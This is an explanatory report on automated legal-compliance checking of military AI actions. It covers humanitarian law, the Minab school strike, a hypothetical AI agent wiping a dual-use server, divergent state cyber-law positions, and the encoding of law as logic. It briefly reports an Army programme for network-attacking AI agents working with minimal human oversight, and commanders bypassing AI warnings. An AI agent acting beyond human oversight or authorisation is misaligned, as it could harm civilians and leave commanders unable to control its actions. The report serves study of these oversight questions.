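# Can Military AI Actions Be Checked Automatically for Legal Compliance?

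## What would a legal-compliance checker for military AI do?

A legal-compliance checker for military AI is software that compares an AI system's proposed action with the law and the orders that bind the state using the system, and returns a verdict before the action goes ahead. The action could be a strike on a building, a change to a drone's route or a command that deletes files on an enemy computer. Armed forces already use AI to find targets and to recommend ways of attacking them. They have also begun to build agents for operations inside enemy networks. Agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The law binds a state's forces whatever tools they use. It is not yet known how much of the legal checking a machine could do.

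The checker takes a proposed action and its context as input. Coordinates and a weapon type aren't enough to judge whether a strike is legal, so the input must also include what is at the coordinates, who is likely to be there and what the attacker hopes to gain. The checker compares the action against the treaties, unwritten international law, domestic statutes and military orders that apply at the time. It then returns *allow*, which lets the action proceed, *deny*, which stops it, or *escalate*, which passes it to a named person. Without escalation, the checker would have to allow or deny actions even when the law or the facts were unclear. But too much escalation makes the checker pointless, because one that escalates every proposal saves no one any work, even though it never allows an unlawful action.

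The same encoded rules might be used to block a military action in advance, advise a commander about it, or audit it afterwards. The checker proper is a gate that does the first of these jobs, which is the most demanding. It has to decide using whatever facts the databases and sensors hold at that moment, perhaps within seconds, and its mistakes take effect at once. Wrongly allowing an action may kill civilians, and wrongly blocking one may leave soldiers without support. Advisory software can be vaguer. It can point out that a clinic stands next door to the target, and the commander can send someone to look again or ignore the remark. An auditor has weeks and can use damage reports and interviews, but must disregard some of what they reveal, because the law judges an attack on the information reasonably available to the attacker beforehand.

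Bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 include parts of each. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, which is escalation. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would have operators assess outputs for compliance with US and international law. Other provisions would require the records needed for an audit. None of these provisions would have software make the legal assessment.

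### The law it would apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Three of its rules matter most in targeting, and the example of a fuel depot beside a block of flats illustrates them.

Distinction is the rule that forces may direct attacks only at military objectives and at people whom the law allows them to attack, such as enemy soldiers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The depot meets this test if the enemy's army draws fuel there, but the flats do not. A depot that also fuels ambulances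 is a dual-use object, one that serves both military and civilian purposes, and its military use can still make it a lawful target. Hospitals and other medical units have special protection in addition to the protection that all civilian objects have.

Even if the target is lawful, the attack must also be proportionate. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Both are forecasts, so the outcome of an attack doesn't settle whether it was lawful. For example, an attack that was expected to cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if it kills nobody.

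Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to verify the target and limit civilian harm, such as confirming that the depot is still in use, choosing a smaller bomb, or waiting until the neighbours have left for work. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the pressure of operations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that a party that chooses a fast AI-enabled method, and so leaves itself no time for verification, cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, but it matters for a checker because speed would be one of the main reasons for buying one.

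Rules of engagement are a state's own orders on when its forces may use force, and they often permit less than IHL does. A government might forbid any strike on a power station without a minister's approval, even where IHL would permit the strike, because it wants to keep an ally or avoid a wider war. Rules of engagement cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. A single authority issues them and can rewrite them in a form that suits a computer. Some, such as a list of forbidden targets, are easy to check automatically, but others are harder because they depend on phrases such as "hostile intent".

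Treaty law binds the states that have joined the treaty. Customary law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. A state's legislature and courts make domestic law, which can restrict its soldiers and officials even where international law has no rule. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that distinction and proportionality bind it as custom. The limits of custom are often disputed. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, maintain that even the treaty's duty to review new weapons before use arguably binds states outside it. A checker's rulebook would therefore have to be specific to one state. France, which has joined the Protocol, could not give its version to the United States unchanged, and on cyber operations states disagree even about rules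 they share.

### Who does the work now

At present, people check military actions for legal compliance. The commander makes the decision with advice from a legal adviser. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that in the US forces these advisers are judge advocates, lawyers who serve inside commands across the military. The questions they advise on come up at each stage of the military's targeting cycle, in which staff develop a target, validate it, attack it and assess the result.

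A checker would not change who answers for the outcome. Assaad and Dorsey write that states and commanders cannot outsource their legal duties to technology, however autonomous the system. A Pentagon official likewise told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". An *allow* verdict would therefore be no defence in itself, though whether it was reasonable to rely on one could matter a good deal in an investigation. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that after a mistaken strike, investigators ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that helped to produce it.

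This arrangement assumes that the commander and lawyer have time to think, but they now have little. In the US-led campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other intelligence and puts possible targets in a queue for commanders. They reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Just Security describes as ten times what the military could process before Maven. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials said much of that work now took minutes.

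### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that they killed 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which the White House disputes.

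The school's land was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The school later had walls around it, separate entrances and a playground, all visible from above. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which recent cuts had shrunk, did not look at the site before the attack.

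Accounts differ on how much AI was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software failed. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts may be compatible, because people could have made the decision using an incorrect record while some of them believed that software was checking it.

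The legal rule that applied at Minab was simple, since a working school with no military use is not a lawful target. But even software that encoded the principle of distinction perfectly would have found a military facility in the same database and returned *allow*, which might have given hurried staff another reason not to look further. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. These functions check the facts, but they are only advisory. Just Security mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If that is right, a gate that blocked the strike in response to those warnings might have saved the school, whereas more advice would not have.

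### What "we follow the law" leaves open

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, in testimony that Lyngaas quotes. The second claim does not support the first, because people can make unlawful decisions. It is also unclear how much humans must decide. A 2023 Pentagon directive, still in force, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves "appropriate" to interpretation. The phrase does not settle how long a person must spend on a target, whether that person must see the evidence or only the recommendation, or how anyone compares the recommendation with the law.

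Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Nearly all the Senate bills require some form of human control, but according to Just Security, none comprehensively defines "meaningful human control".

The limits on military AI are also being disputed in court. Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models, which US forces reportedly used with Maven in the Iran campaign, would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes in March 2026. A California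 court ruled against one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Whichever side wins, somebody has to apply the "all lawful purposes" limit to each individual action.

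### The server case

Most public argument concerns missiles, but the US Army also wants AI agents that attack computers. Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) describes Army Cyber Command documents on a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would find their own way through networks and "neutralize" targets there. The programme's project page calls for a tool that works "with minimal human oversight", and experts have warned that such agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to their target, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). It is not publicly known whether a working version exists. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying in October that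 all the work of the command's agents currently has "a human in the loop". He expects this practice to loosen as the agents prove themselves.

A hypothetical case shows what a checker would face. States A and B are at war. A's AI agent has found a server in B that schedules fuel deliveries to B's army, and it proposes to wipe the server. The server also runs the software a civilian hospital uses to manage its blood supply. The agent would reach the server through a rented computer in a neutral country, State C. For the purposes of domestic law, A is the United States.

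A lawyer who received this proposal would have to ask at least the following:

- Does wiping data, with no physical damage to the machine, count as an "attack" at all, so that distinction and proportionality apply in full?
- Is the server a military objective, and does the hospital's use of it alter the answer?
- Does the special protection of medical units extend to hospital software on a machine that the army shares?
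- If the wipe delays transfusions, is that incidental harm, and how much of it would be excessive when the gain is a delay in fuel deliveries?
- Which precautions are feasible? Could the agent delete the fuel schedule alone, and must A find out first whether the hospital keeps a backup?
- May A send the operation through a computer in C without C's consent? Could doing so amount to a use of force against C, which the UN Charter prohibits, or even to an armed attack, the threshold at which the Charter permits self-defence?
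- Who in the United States has the legal authority to order this, and do American statutes against computer misuse apply to the people who carry it out?
- Do A's rules of engagement let an agent take this step, or do they reserve it for a senior commander?

For software to return a sound verdict on the server, three conditions must hold. Somebody must be able to write the rules in a form that a computer can evaluate, including rules whose meaning states dispute. The facts must be available before the agent acts, and an agent looking for fuel schedules might miss the hospital's blood software. Where a rule uses terms that call for judgement, such as "excessive" and "feasible", somebody must either specify that judgement closely enough for a machine to apply it or leave it to a person.

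## Which law would it check a cyber operation against?

The UN Charter, the treaties and customary rules of IHL, the law of neutrality, American statutes and a set of partly secret orders all apply to the wipe of B's server. States interpret some of these differently, so whoever builds a checker has to decide whose interpretation it will use before encoding anything.

### The international rules

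Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that no state denies that both articles apply to cyber operations, and that every state that has addressed the question judges an operation by its consequences. Between A and B, the articles mainly determine whether A may fight the war. A's government decides that for the war as a whole, and a checker would take the decision as given. The articles also matter for State C, because A is not at war with C. An operation that wrecked C's machines could be an unlawful use of force against C, but using one computer there that keeps working would fall far short of that.

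Even here, countries set the legal thresholds differently. Most NATO allies place the threshold for an armed attack above that for a use of force, while the United States does not separate the two. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports this from a survey of allied positions by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn.

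Additional Protocol I is the central treaty on the conduct of war. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, and Article 52 contains the two-part test for what counts as one. Article 51 prohibits disproportionate attacks and indiscriminate ones, meaning those that do not or cannot distinguish military from civilian targets. Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Kudrin's *Cracking the Code* counts 174 parties to the treaty. The United States is not a party, so customary law binds it instead.

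*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes these rules as custom that all states must follow. That is right for the main principles, but custom does not match the treaty in every provision. Article 57(3) requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives, for a similar advantage, to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic think it could oblige an attacker to delete data instead of damaging a data centre's hardware. The US government has taken the view that Article 57(3) is not custom. A checker loaded with the Protocol's text would therefore hold A to a duty that its government rejects. This may not matter much in the server case, because A accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and deleting only the fuel schedule would be one if the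 agent can do it.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which the United States has joined, also applies because of the hospital. Under Article 18, civilian hospitals may never be the object of attack, and the parties must respect and protect them at all times. Under Article 19, a hospital loses that protection only if it is used, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning has gone unheeded. *Twenty Years On* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) treats the special protection of medical facilities separately from the question of which cyber operations are attacks. This matters because a duty to respect a hospital can cover interference with its work that falls short of an attack.

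It is less certain how far the duty extends to the server. A does not want to harm the hospital, and the hospital is not responsible for the army's use of the machine. The duty could mean that A must not knowingly disable software the hospital needs, or that A must weigh the hospital's loss like any other incidental harm. Whoever writes a rulebook has to adopt one of these readings or have the system escalate the decision.

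Neutrality law governs the route through C. Its main text for land warfare is Hague Convention V of 1907, to which the United States is also a party. Article 2 forbids belligerents to move troops or munitions across neutral territory, but under Article 8 a neutral state need not stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables. Malware that crosses C resembles both a munition and a telegram. The US Defense Department says in its *Law of War Manual* that belligerents may route data through a neutral state's publicly available networks. It adds that this appears to hold even for a cyber weapon, provided the destruction happens only in the enemy state.

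That reading favours A, but A's agent has also rented a computer in C, where it may store tools and issue commands. That looks more like operating from neutral territory than like sending traffic across it. A careful rulebook would have separate rules for passing through a network and for using a machine on it as a base.

### A rulebook that no state has adopted

A programmer who wanted all this in one place would probably start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017. Nineteen international lawyers wrote it in a project that the CCDCOE hosted. Each of its 154 numbered rules has a commentary that explains the reasoning and often records where the experts disagreed. According to the CCDCOE's page on the manual, it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

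The manual isn't law. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, and Pakkam write that only states can make international law or interpret it authoritatively. Governments still tend to draw on the manual when they write their own positions, but they don't always follow it. The manual's experts unanimously treated sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach, and the British government rejects that view. A British checker built straight from the manual would therefore block some operations under a rule that Britain doesn't accept.

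A successor, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, has been in preparation for several years. Schmitt said in the University of Reading's announcement that one reason for the project was that states were taking positions on how the law applies. In August 2026, Just Security's page on Marko Milanovic, the co-general editor, still described the project as ongoing. The most complete set of rules available to a programmer therefore dates from 2017 and predates most of the national positions.

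### Where states disagree

A state position is a government's declared reading of a disputed rule. Only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. Many of these positions don't address questions a checker would need answered. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 positions that mention the notion of an attack. Twelve take a wide view of it, six take a narrow one, and six don't commit themselves. They found only 11 positions on whether data is an object. Seven states say it is, two say it isn't, and two are undecided.

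The table lists some of the states on each side of three disputes. The names come from Biggio and Kastelic and from the CCDCOE's online legal toolkit, including its pages on sovereignty and *Attack (international humanitarian law)*.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is sovereignty a rule that a cyber operation can breach? | Austria, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Netherlands, Norway | United Kingdom, with some US support |
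| Can loss of function alone make an operation an "attack"? | Austria, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Japan | Denmark, Israel, Peru |
| Is data an "object" under IHL? | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany | Denmark, Israel |

The sovereignty dispute affects the route through C. On the British view, A cannot breach C's sovereignty as such by using the rented computer, so a checker would move on to the rules on neutrality and the use of force. By contrast, France's armed forces ministry wrote, in a passage quoted by the CCDCOE, that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may be a breach of sovereignty. Norway's test, also on the CCDCOE toolkit, depends on the operation's nature, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences. Most NATO allies would disregard negligible effects, according to ComplexDiscovery.

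A's agent might pass the Norwegian test easily but have trouble with the French one. A paid for the computer, so the hosting company has authorised some use of it, but C's government has not agreed to a military operation. This may or may not count as "unauthorised penetration". According to the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, Israel's position is that states sometimes conduct operations that pass through computers in other countries, and that it is unclear whether this violates territorial sovereignty.

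It also matters whose legal position the checker applies. A's checker would normally apply A's reading of the law, but if C were France, C could consider an operation unlawful even though A's checker had allowed it. A sensible design would base the verdict on A's position and also show the commander C's position, because C's reaction could harm A more than delaying B's fuel would help it.

How "attack" is defined determines how much of IHL applies to the wipe. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence. Israel considers a cyber operation an attack only if A expects it to cause death, injury or physical damage. Under that view, a wipe that merely deleted the fuel schedule would not be an attack, so the proportionality rule and the specific precautions for attacks would not apply. A would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and the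 hospital would keep its special protection.

The rules that still apply to operations short of an attack are also hard to identify. Biggio and Kastelic state at one point that these operations must comply with distinction. But in their worked example of a wiper, a type of malware that destroys data, they conclude that such an operation would also escape distinction. The difficulty may arise because Article 48 uses the word "operations" and Article 52 uses "attacks". A programmer would have to know which of the two readings A's government accepts.

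Kudrin quotes the French definition, under which an operation is an attack if the targeted system no longer provides the service it was set up for, even temporarily. A reversible effect still counts when the victim has to act to restore the system. The wipe would meet that test, so all the rules on attacks would apply. Kudrin also describes an intermediate view, under which loss of function counts only if the victim must replace physical parts or, for some experts, reinstall the operating system. If having to reinstall the operating system is enough, wiping the whole disk would be an attack, but deleting a few files might not be.

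Israel's definition of an attack includes operations expected to cause death or injury. If A expects patients to die because their transfusions come late, the wipe is therefore an attack on both Israel's and France's views. Their disagreement matters most when A does not expect anyone to be hurt, perhaps because the hospital has a good backup or because the agent never found the blood software.

Some positions are hard to classify. In 2020 New Zealand wrote that a cyber operation must kill, injure or do physical damage to be an attack, but it counted loss of functionality as damage if it was "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent and irreversible loss, and put New Zealand on the narrow side. The CCDCOE lists it on the wide side, with France and Germany. Both readings are reasonable, but a checker has to use one, and only New Zealand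 can say which is right. New Zealand published a further position in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, so a rulebook based only on the 2020 text would already be out of date.

A's target depends on whether data counts as an object, which is disputed. If it does not, A is attacking a server. The army's use of the server could make it a military objective, and the loss of the hospital's records would count only through its effects on patients or equipment. If data is an object, the disk holds at least two objects: the fuel schedule, which A may be allowed to destroy, and the blood records, which are civilian. Biggio and Kastelic argue that malware that does not distinguish between military and civilian data would be indiscriminate. On that reading, the checker should deny the full wipe, whatever A hopes to gain from it.

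The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, supports the wider protection. It argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical records and bank accounts, would leave an important gap. Opponents rely on the ordinary meaning of "object", which lawyers have traditionally taken to be something visible and tangible. The question arises often in practice. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) counts more than 15 types of wiper, malware that destroys data, that Russian perpetrators have used in the war against Ukraine.

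A whole building does not become a single target because data is treated as intangible. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* analyses a data centre's buildings, its servers, and its data and applications separately. A checker would need this breakdown whether or not data is treated as intangible, so it would need a record of what each machine does and for whom.

For A, the public record doesn't clearly settle how the checker should define "attack" or treat "data". Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that states should consider whether an operation's effects are kinetic or non-kinetic, the nature and scope of those effects, and the operation's connection to the conflict, but these factors don't set a threshold. The United States also hasn't taken a public position on whether data is an object. A's lawyers may have firmer guidance in private.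 If they don't, the checker could evaluate a proposal under both readings and escalate only when the verdicts differ.

In the server case, the full wipe could pass on the narrow reading and fail on the wide one, so it would go to a person. Deleting the fuel schedule alone would probably pass on both, because even on the wide reading it is an attack on a military objective with little incidental harm. A less destructive proposal can sometimes avoid an unresolved legal dispute.

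### American and British law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so wiping data counts. A protected computer can be outside the United States if its use affects American commerce or communications. That could easily include the rented machine in C and might include B's server.

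Subsection (f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. It does not mention the armed forces. Some military organisations, such as the National Security Agency, are also intelligence agencies, but wiping a server to delay fuel is hard to describe as intelligence work. It may be easier to describe as "protective" activity, but the exemption would still apply only to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

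American government lawyers generally read criminal statutes as allowing an exception for officials who act under lawful public authority, so a military hacker is not necessarily a criminal. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel used this reasoning to conclude that a statute on killing Americans abroad did not cover a lawful military operation. The same argument would apply to section 1030, and Congress has strengthened it by passing laws that expressly provide for military cyber operations. But the argument protects only lawful operations approved by someone with the power to approve them. If an agent went beyond its orders, the people who launched it could not rely on the approval so easily.

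The main authority is section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for operations in cyberspace and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them, including clandestinely. An earlier provision, from 2012, affirms that the department may conduct offensive cyber operations at the President's direction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this power is subject to the same legal regimes as conventional operations, including the law of armed conflict. American law therefore also requires compliance with the law of armed conflict, so a checker could not clear the wipe under the statute without resolving the questions of international law.

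Sections 395 and 396 deal with notifying Congress. Under section 395, the Secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The definition mainly covers operations against countries with which US forces are not openly engaged in hostilities. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395* lists the risk criteria, which include medium or high collateral effects and the chance of political retaliation or unintended detection. The Secretary can also choose to notify Congress of other operations. Because A is openly at war with B, the wipe would probably fall outside the definition, but an intended effect on C's computer might bring the operation within it.

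Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the armed forces use a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved the capability for that use. That could apply to the wiping tool even in an acknowledged war. Neither section requires Congress to consent to the operation, so a missing notice is no reason for a *deny* verdict. The checker could attach a deadline to an *allow* verdict and send it to whoever writes the notices. These duties are among the easier ones to automate, although lawyers still disagree about the framework as a whole. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) describes the domestic regime for military cyber operations as open to numerous interpretations.

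Britain has a similar problem, though its law is somewhat clearer for intelligence agencies. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access and impairment a crime, but preserves powers under other legislation. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a Secretary of State authorise acts abroad by the Secret Intelligence Service and the signals agency GCHQ, removing liability under UK law for the authorised acts. Section 7 does not cover the armed forces as such. The National Cyber Force, which carries out British offensive operations, is a partnership between defence and intelligence bodies, so a British checker would need different fields from an American one to record which organisation was acting and under which power.

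### The cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, require their parties to make hacking a crime under domestic law and to help one another investigate it. Neither treaty sets rules for how armed forces may fight. The Budapest offences cover only conduct "without right". According to the convention's official explanatory report, this leaves lawful government action, including action to protect national security, unaffected.

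The treaties can still affect the server operation indirectly. C may have a hacking law because it joined one of them, and its police could investigate the people who rented the computer, perhaps with help from other parties to the treaty. A's view that its operators acted lawfully would not bind C's courts. The checker should report possible prosecution in C to the commander as a risk, since it does not make the operation unlawful under the law that binds A.

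### Setting the checker for one state

Each state needs its own settings, because a checker that averaged the published positions or followed the majority would not apply the law as any government understands it. These settings can conflict within an alliance. Denmark and France are both in NATO but differ on loss of function and on data, so a Danish and a French officer planning the same wipe could get different verdicts from two correctly working checkers. ComplexDiscovery reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members have taken a public position on cyber law, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration, and that the survey proposes a formal common position. Until there is one, a coalition would have to run several rulebooks and decide whether one state's *deny* blocks the operation for everyone.

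The settings will also change. Belgium published its position in 2025, and Estonia has signalled that it will revise its own. A permanent UN forum on the subject began work in 2026, which will probably prompt more statements. Each change could alter the results for actions already checked, so somebody with legal authority would have to approve the new version, date it and keep the old one for investigators. If a government has said nothing on a point, the software must not treat that silence as agreement with the government's allies.

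In any case, the checker would need more than the public documents. Section 394 requires an operation to be "appropriately authorized" but does not identify the officer who may authorise this wipe. That depends on presidential directives, delegations to commanders, operation orders and rules of engagement, many of them classified. For example, the government has not published the full text of NSPM-13, a 2018 presidential memorandum on offensive cyber operations. Without these documents, the checker could establish that the server is a lawful target but not whether A's agent was authorised to wipe it.

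## How is a legal rule turned into something a computer can evaluate?

Once A's lawyers have decided how A interprets each rule, someone has to rewrite the rules as conditions a program can test. Computer scientists call this formalisation and have applied it to civilian law since the 1980s. The rule protecting civilian hospitals, in Articles 18 and 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, is short enough to show the steps.

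### From text to code

The encoder, who may be a lawyer, a programmer or a team of both, starts by choosing the authoritative text. The Convention's English and French versions have equal authority, so the encoder has to check any unclear English word against the French. Customary law has no official text, so for the United States an encoder would probably work from the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* and record that choice.

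Someone encoding a rule can easily choose too little text. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) encoded the Korean rule that decides whether a company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. The rule is spread across a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the transitional clauses at the end of amending laws. One of those clauses, which the statute's main text doesn't mention, let companies that had qualified under the old criteria keep their status until March 2018. Without the clause, Bae's code matched 83% to 86% of the statuses that listed companies reported for themselves for 2015 to 2017, and adding it raised the match to about 90%.

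Next, the encoder defines the objects that the rules are about and the predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions that can be true of those objects. The hospital rule needs at least `hospital(x)`, which is true when x is a civilian hospital. It is false of the server because the server is a computer. The encoder could add `serves(x, y)`, meaning that machine x runs software that hospital y depends on, and extend the protection to such machines. This choice determines whether the code applies a wide or narrow reading of the duty to respect hospitals, and a programmer could easily make it without noticing that it is a legal one.

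Ordinary logic deals with what is true, whereas law mostly deals with what people must, may or must not do. Deontic logic adds operators for this: O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. One line connects them:

`F a  ↔  O ¬a  ↔  ¬P a`

A prohibition on action a is equivalent to an obligation not to do a, and to a lack of permission to do it. The operators separate duties from facts, so `O a` (a is obligatory) and `¬a` (a is not done) can both be true, in which case someone is breaking a rule. A checker can treat each prohibition as a constraint and deny any proposed action that matches one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote the laws of war as constraints in his design for an autonomous weapon. If the checker permits every action it cannot show to be forbidden, it can wrongly allow an action because the encoder forgot a rule.

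Laws tend to put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies:

`hospital(x) ⇒ protected(x), unless harmful_acts(x) ∧ warning_unheeded(x)`

The double arrow means "normally". The encoder writes the exception as a second rule and ranks it above the first. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) explains how software reasons with such rules. To reach a conclusion, the software needs a rule whose conditions all hold. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, it must also find either a condition that fails or a higher-ranked rule that defeats it. The encoder can therefore add an exception discovered late without rewriting the general rule. Ranking also resolves conflicts between IHL and A's rules of engagement, so that a prohibition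 in either defeats a permission in the other.

Time comes into the hospital rule as well, because the warning has to precede the loss of protection. Temporal logic has operators such as □, "at every moment", and ◇, "at some later moment". A version that measures time can express a deadline, such as the 48 hours for notifying Congress of a sensitive military cyber operation:

`□ (operation_ends → ◇≤48h notice_given)`

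The rule requires notice within 48 hours after any operation ends. Each rule also needs the dates it was in force and a list of the states it binds.

Finally, the encoder links each line of code to the provision it is based on. Without these links, nobody could tell which lines to change when A's manual is revised, and a lawyer reviewing a *deny* would see which condition had failed but not its legal basis. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes LegalRuleML, a standard file format for legal rules that can store these links, along with dates and deontic operators.

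### Citizenship, benefits and traffic

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that about 150 of the rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, in the logic programming language Prolog. It estimates that the whole act came to about 500 rules. The program asked the user for facts, such as a date of birth, and could list the rules behind each conclusion.

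The team had picked a fairly self-contained act that court rulings had not yet complicated, but they still had to work by trial and error. They first wrote the predicate "x is a parent of y", then reached a section under which a child could become legitimate when its parents married. They had to change the predicate to "x is a parent of y on date z" and revise every rule that used it. They left vague phrases such as "good character" undefined. The program treated these conditions as met and gave qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

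The word "not" caused more trouble. Prolog treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This rule, called negation as failure, is safe only when the database contains every relevant fact. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. A simple use of negation as failure then treats this as proof that neither does, which rebuts the presumption and denies the infant citizenship, the opposite of what Parliament intended. The team avoided this by asking the user for the missing facts. IHL contains a presumption of the same form for objects that may be civilian.

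The nationality program remained an experiment, tried on a limited number of cases. Work on tax and benefits law has gone further. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language in which each paragraph of a statute sits beside the code for it. Its core is a logic of defaults and exceptions. For example, US tax law lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from selling their home, and a later paragraph substitutes $500,000 for some married couples. A conventional program would merge the two into one formula, but Catala keeps the second figure as a separate exception beside its own paragraph, where a lawyer can check it. When the Catala team encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official software.

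Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to law that has well-defined terms and generally needs no human judgement to apply. Even this law still requires some judgement. France's tax authority, the DGFiP, has a Catala version of the income tax, and its online task list has a label for tasks that require legal interpretation.

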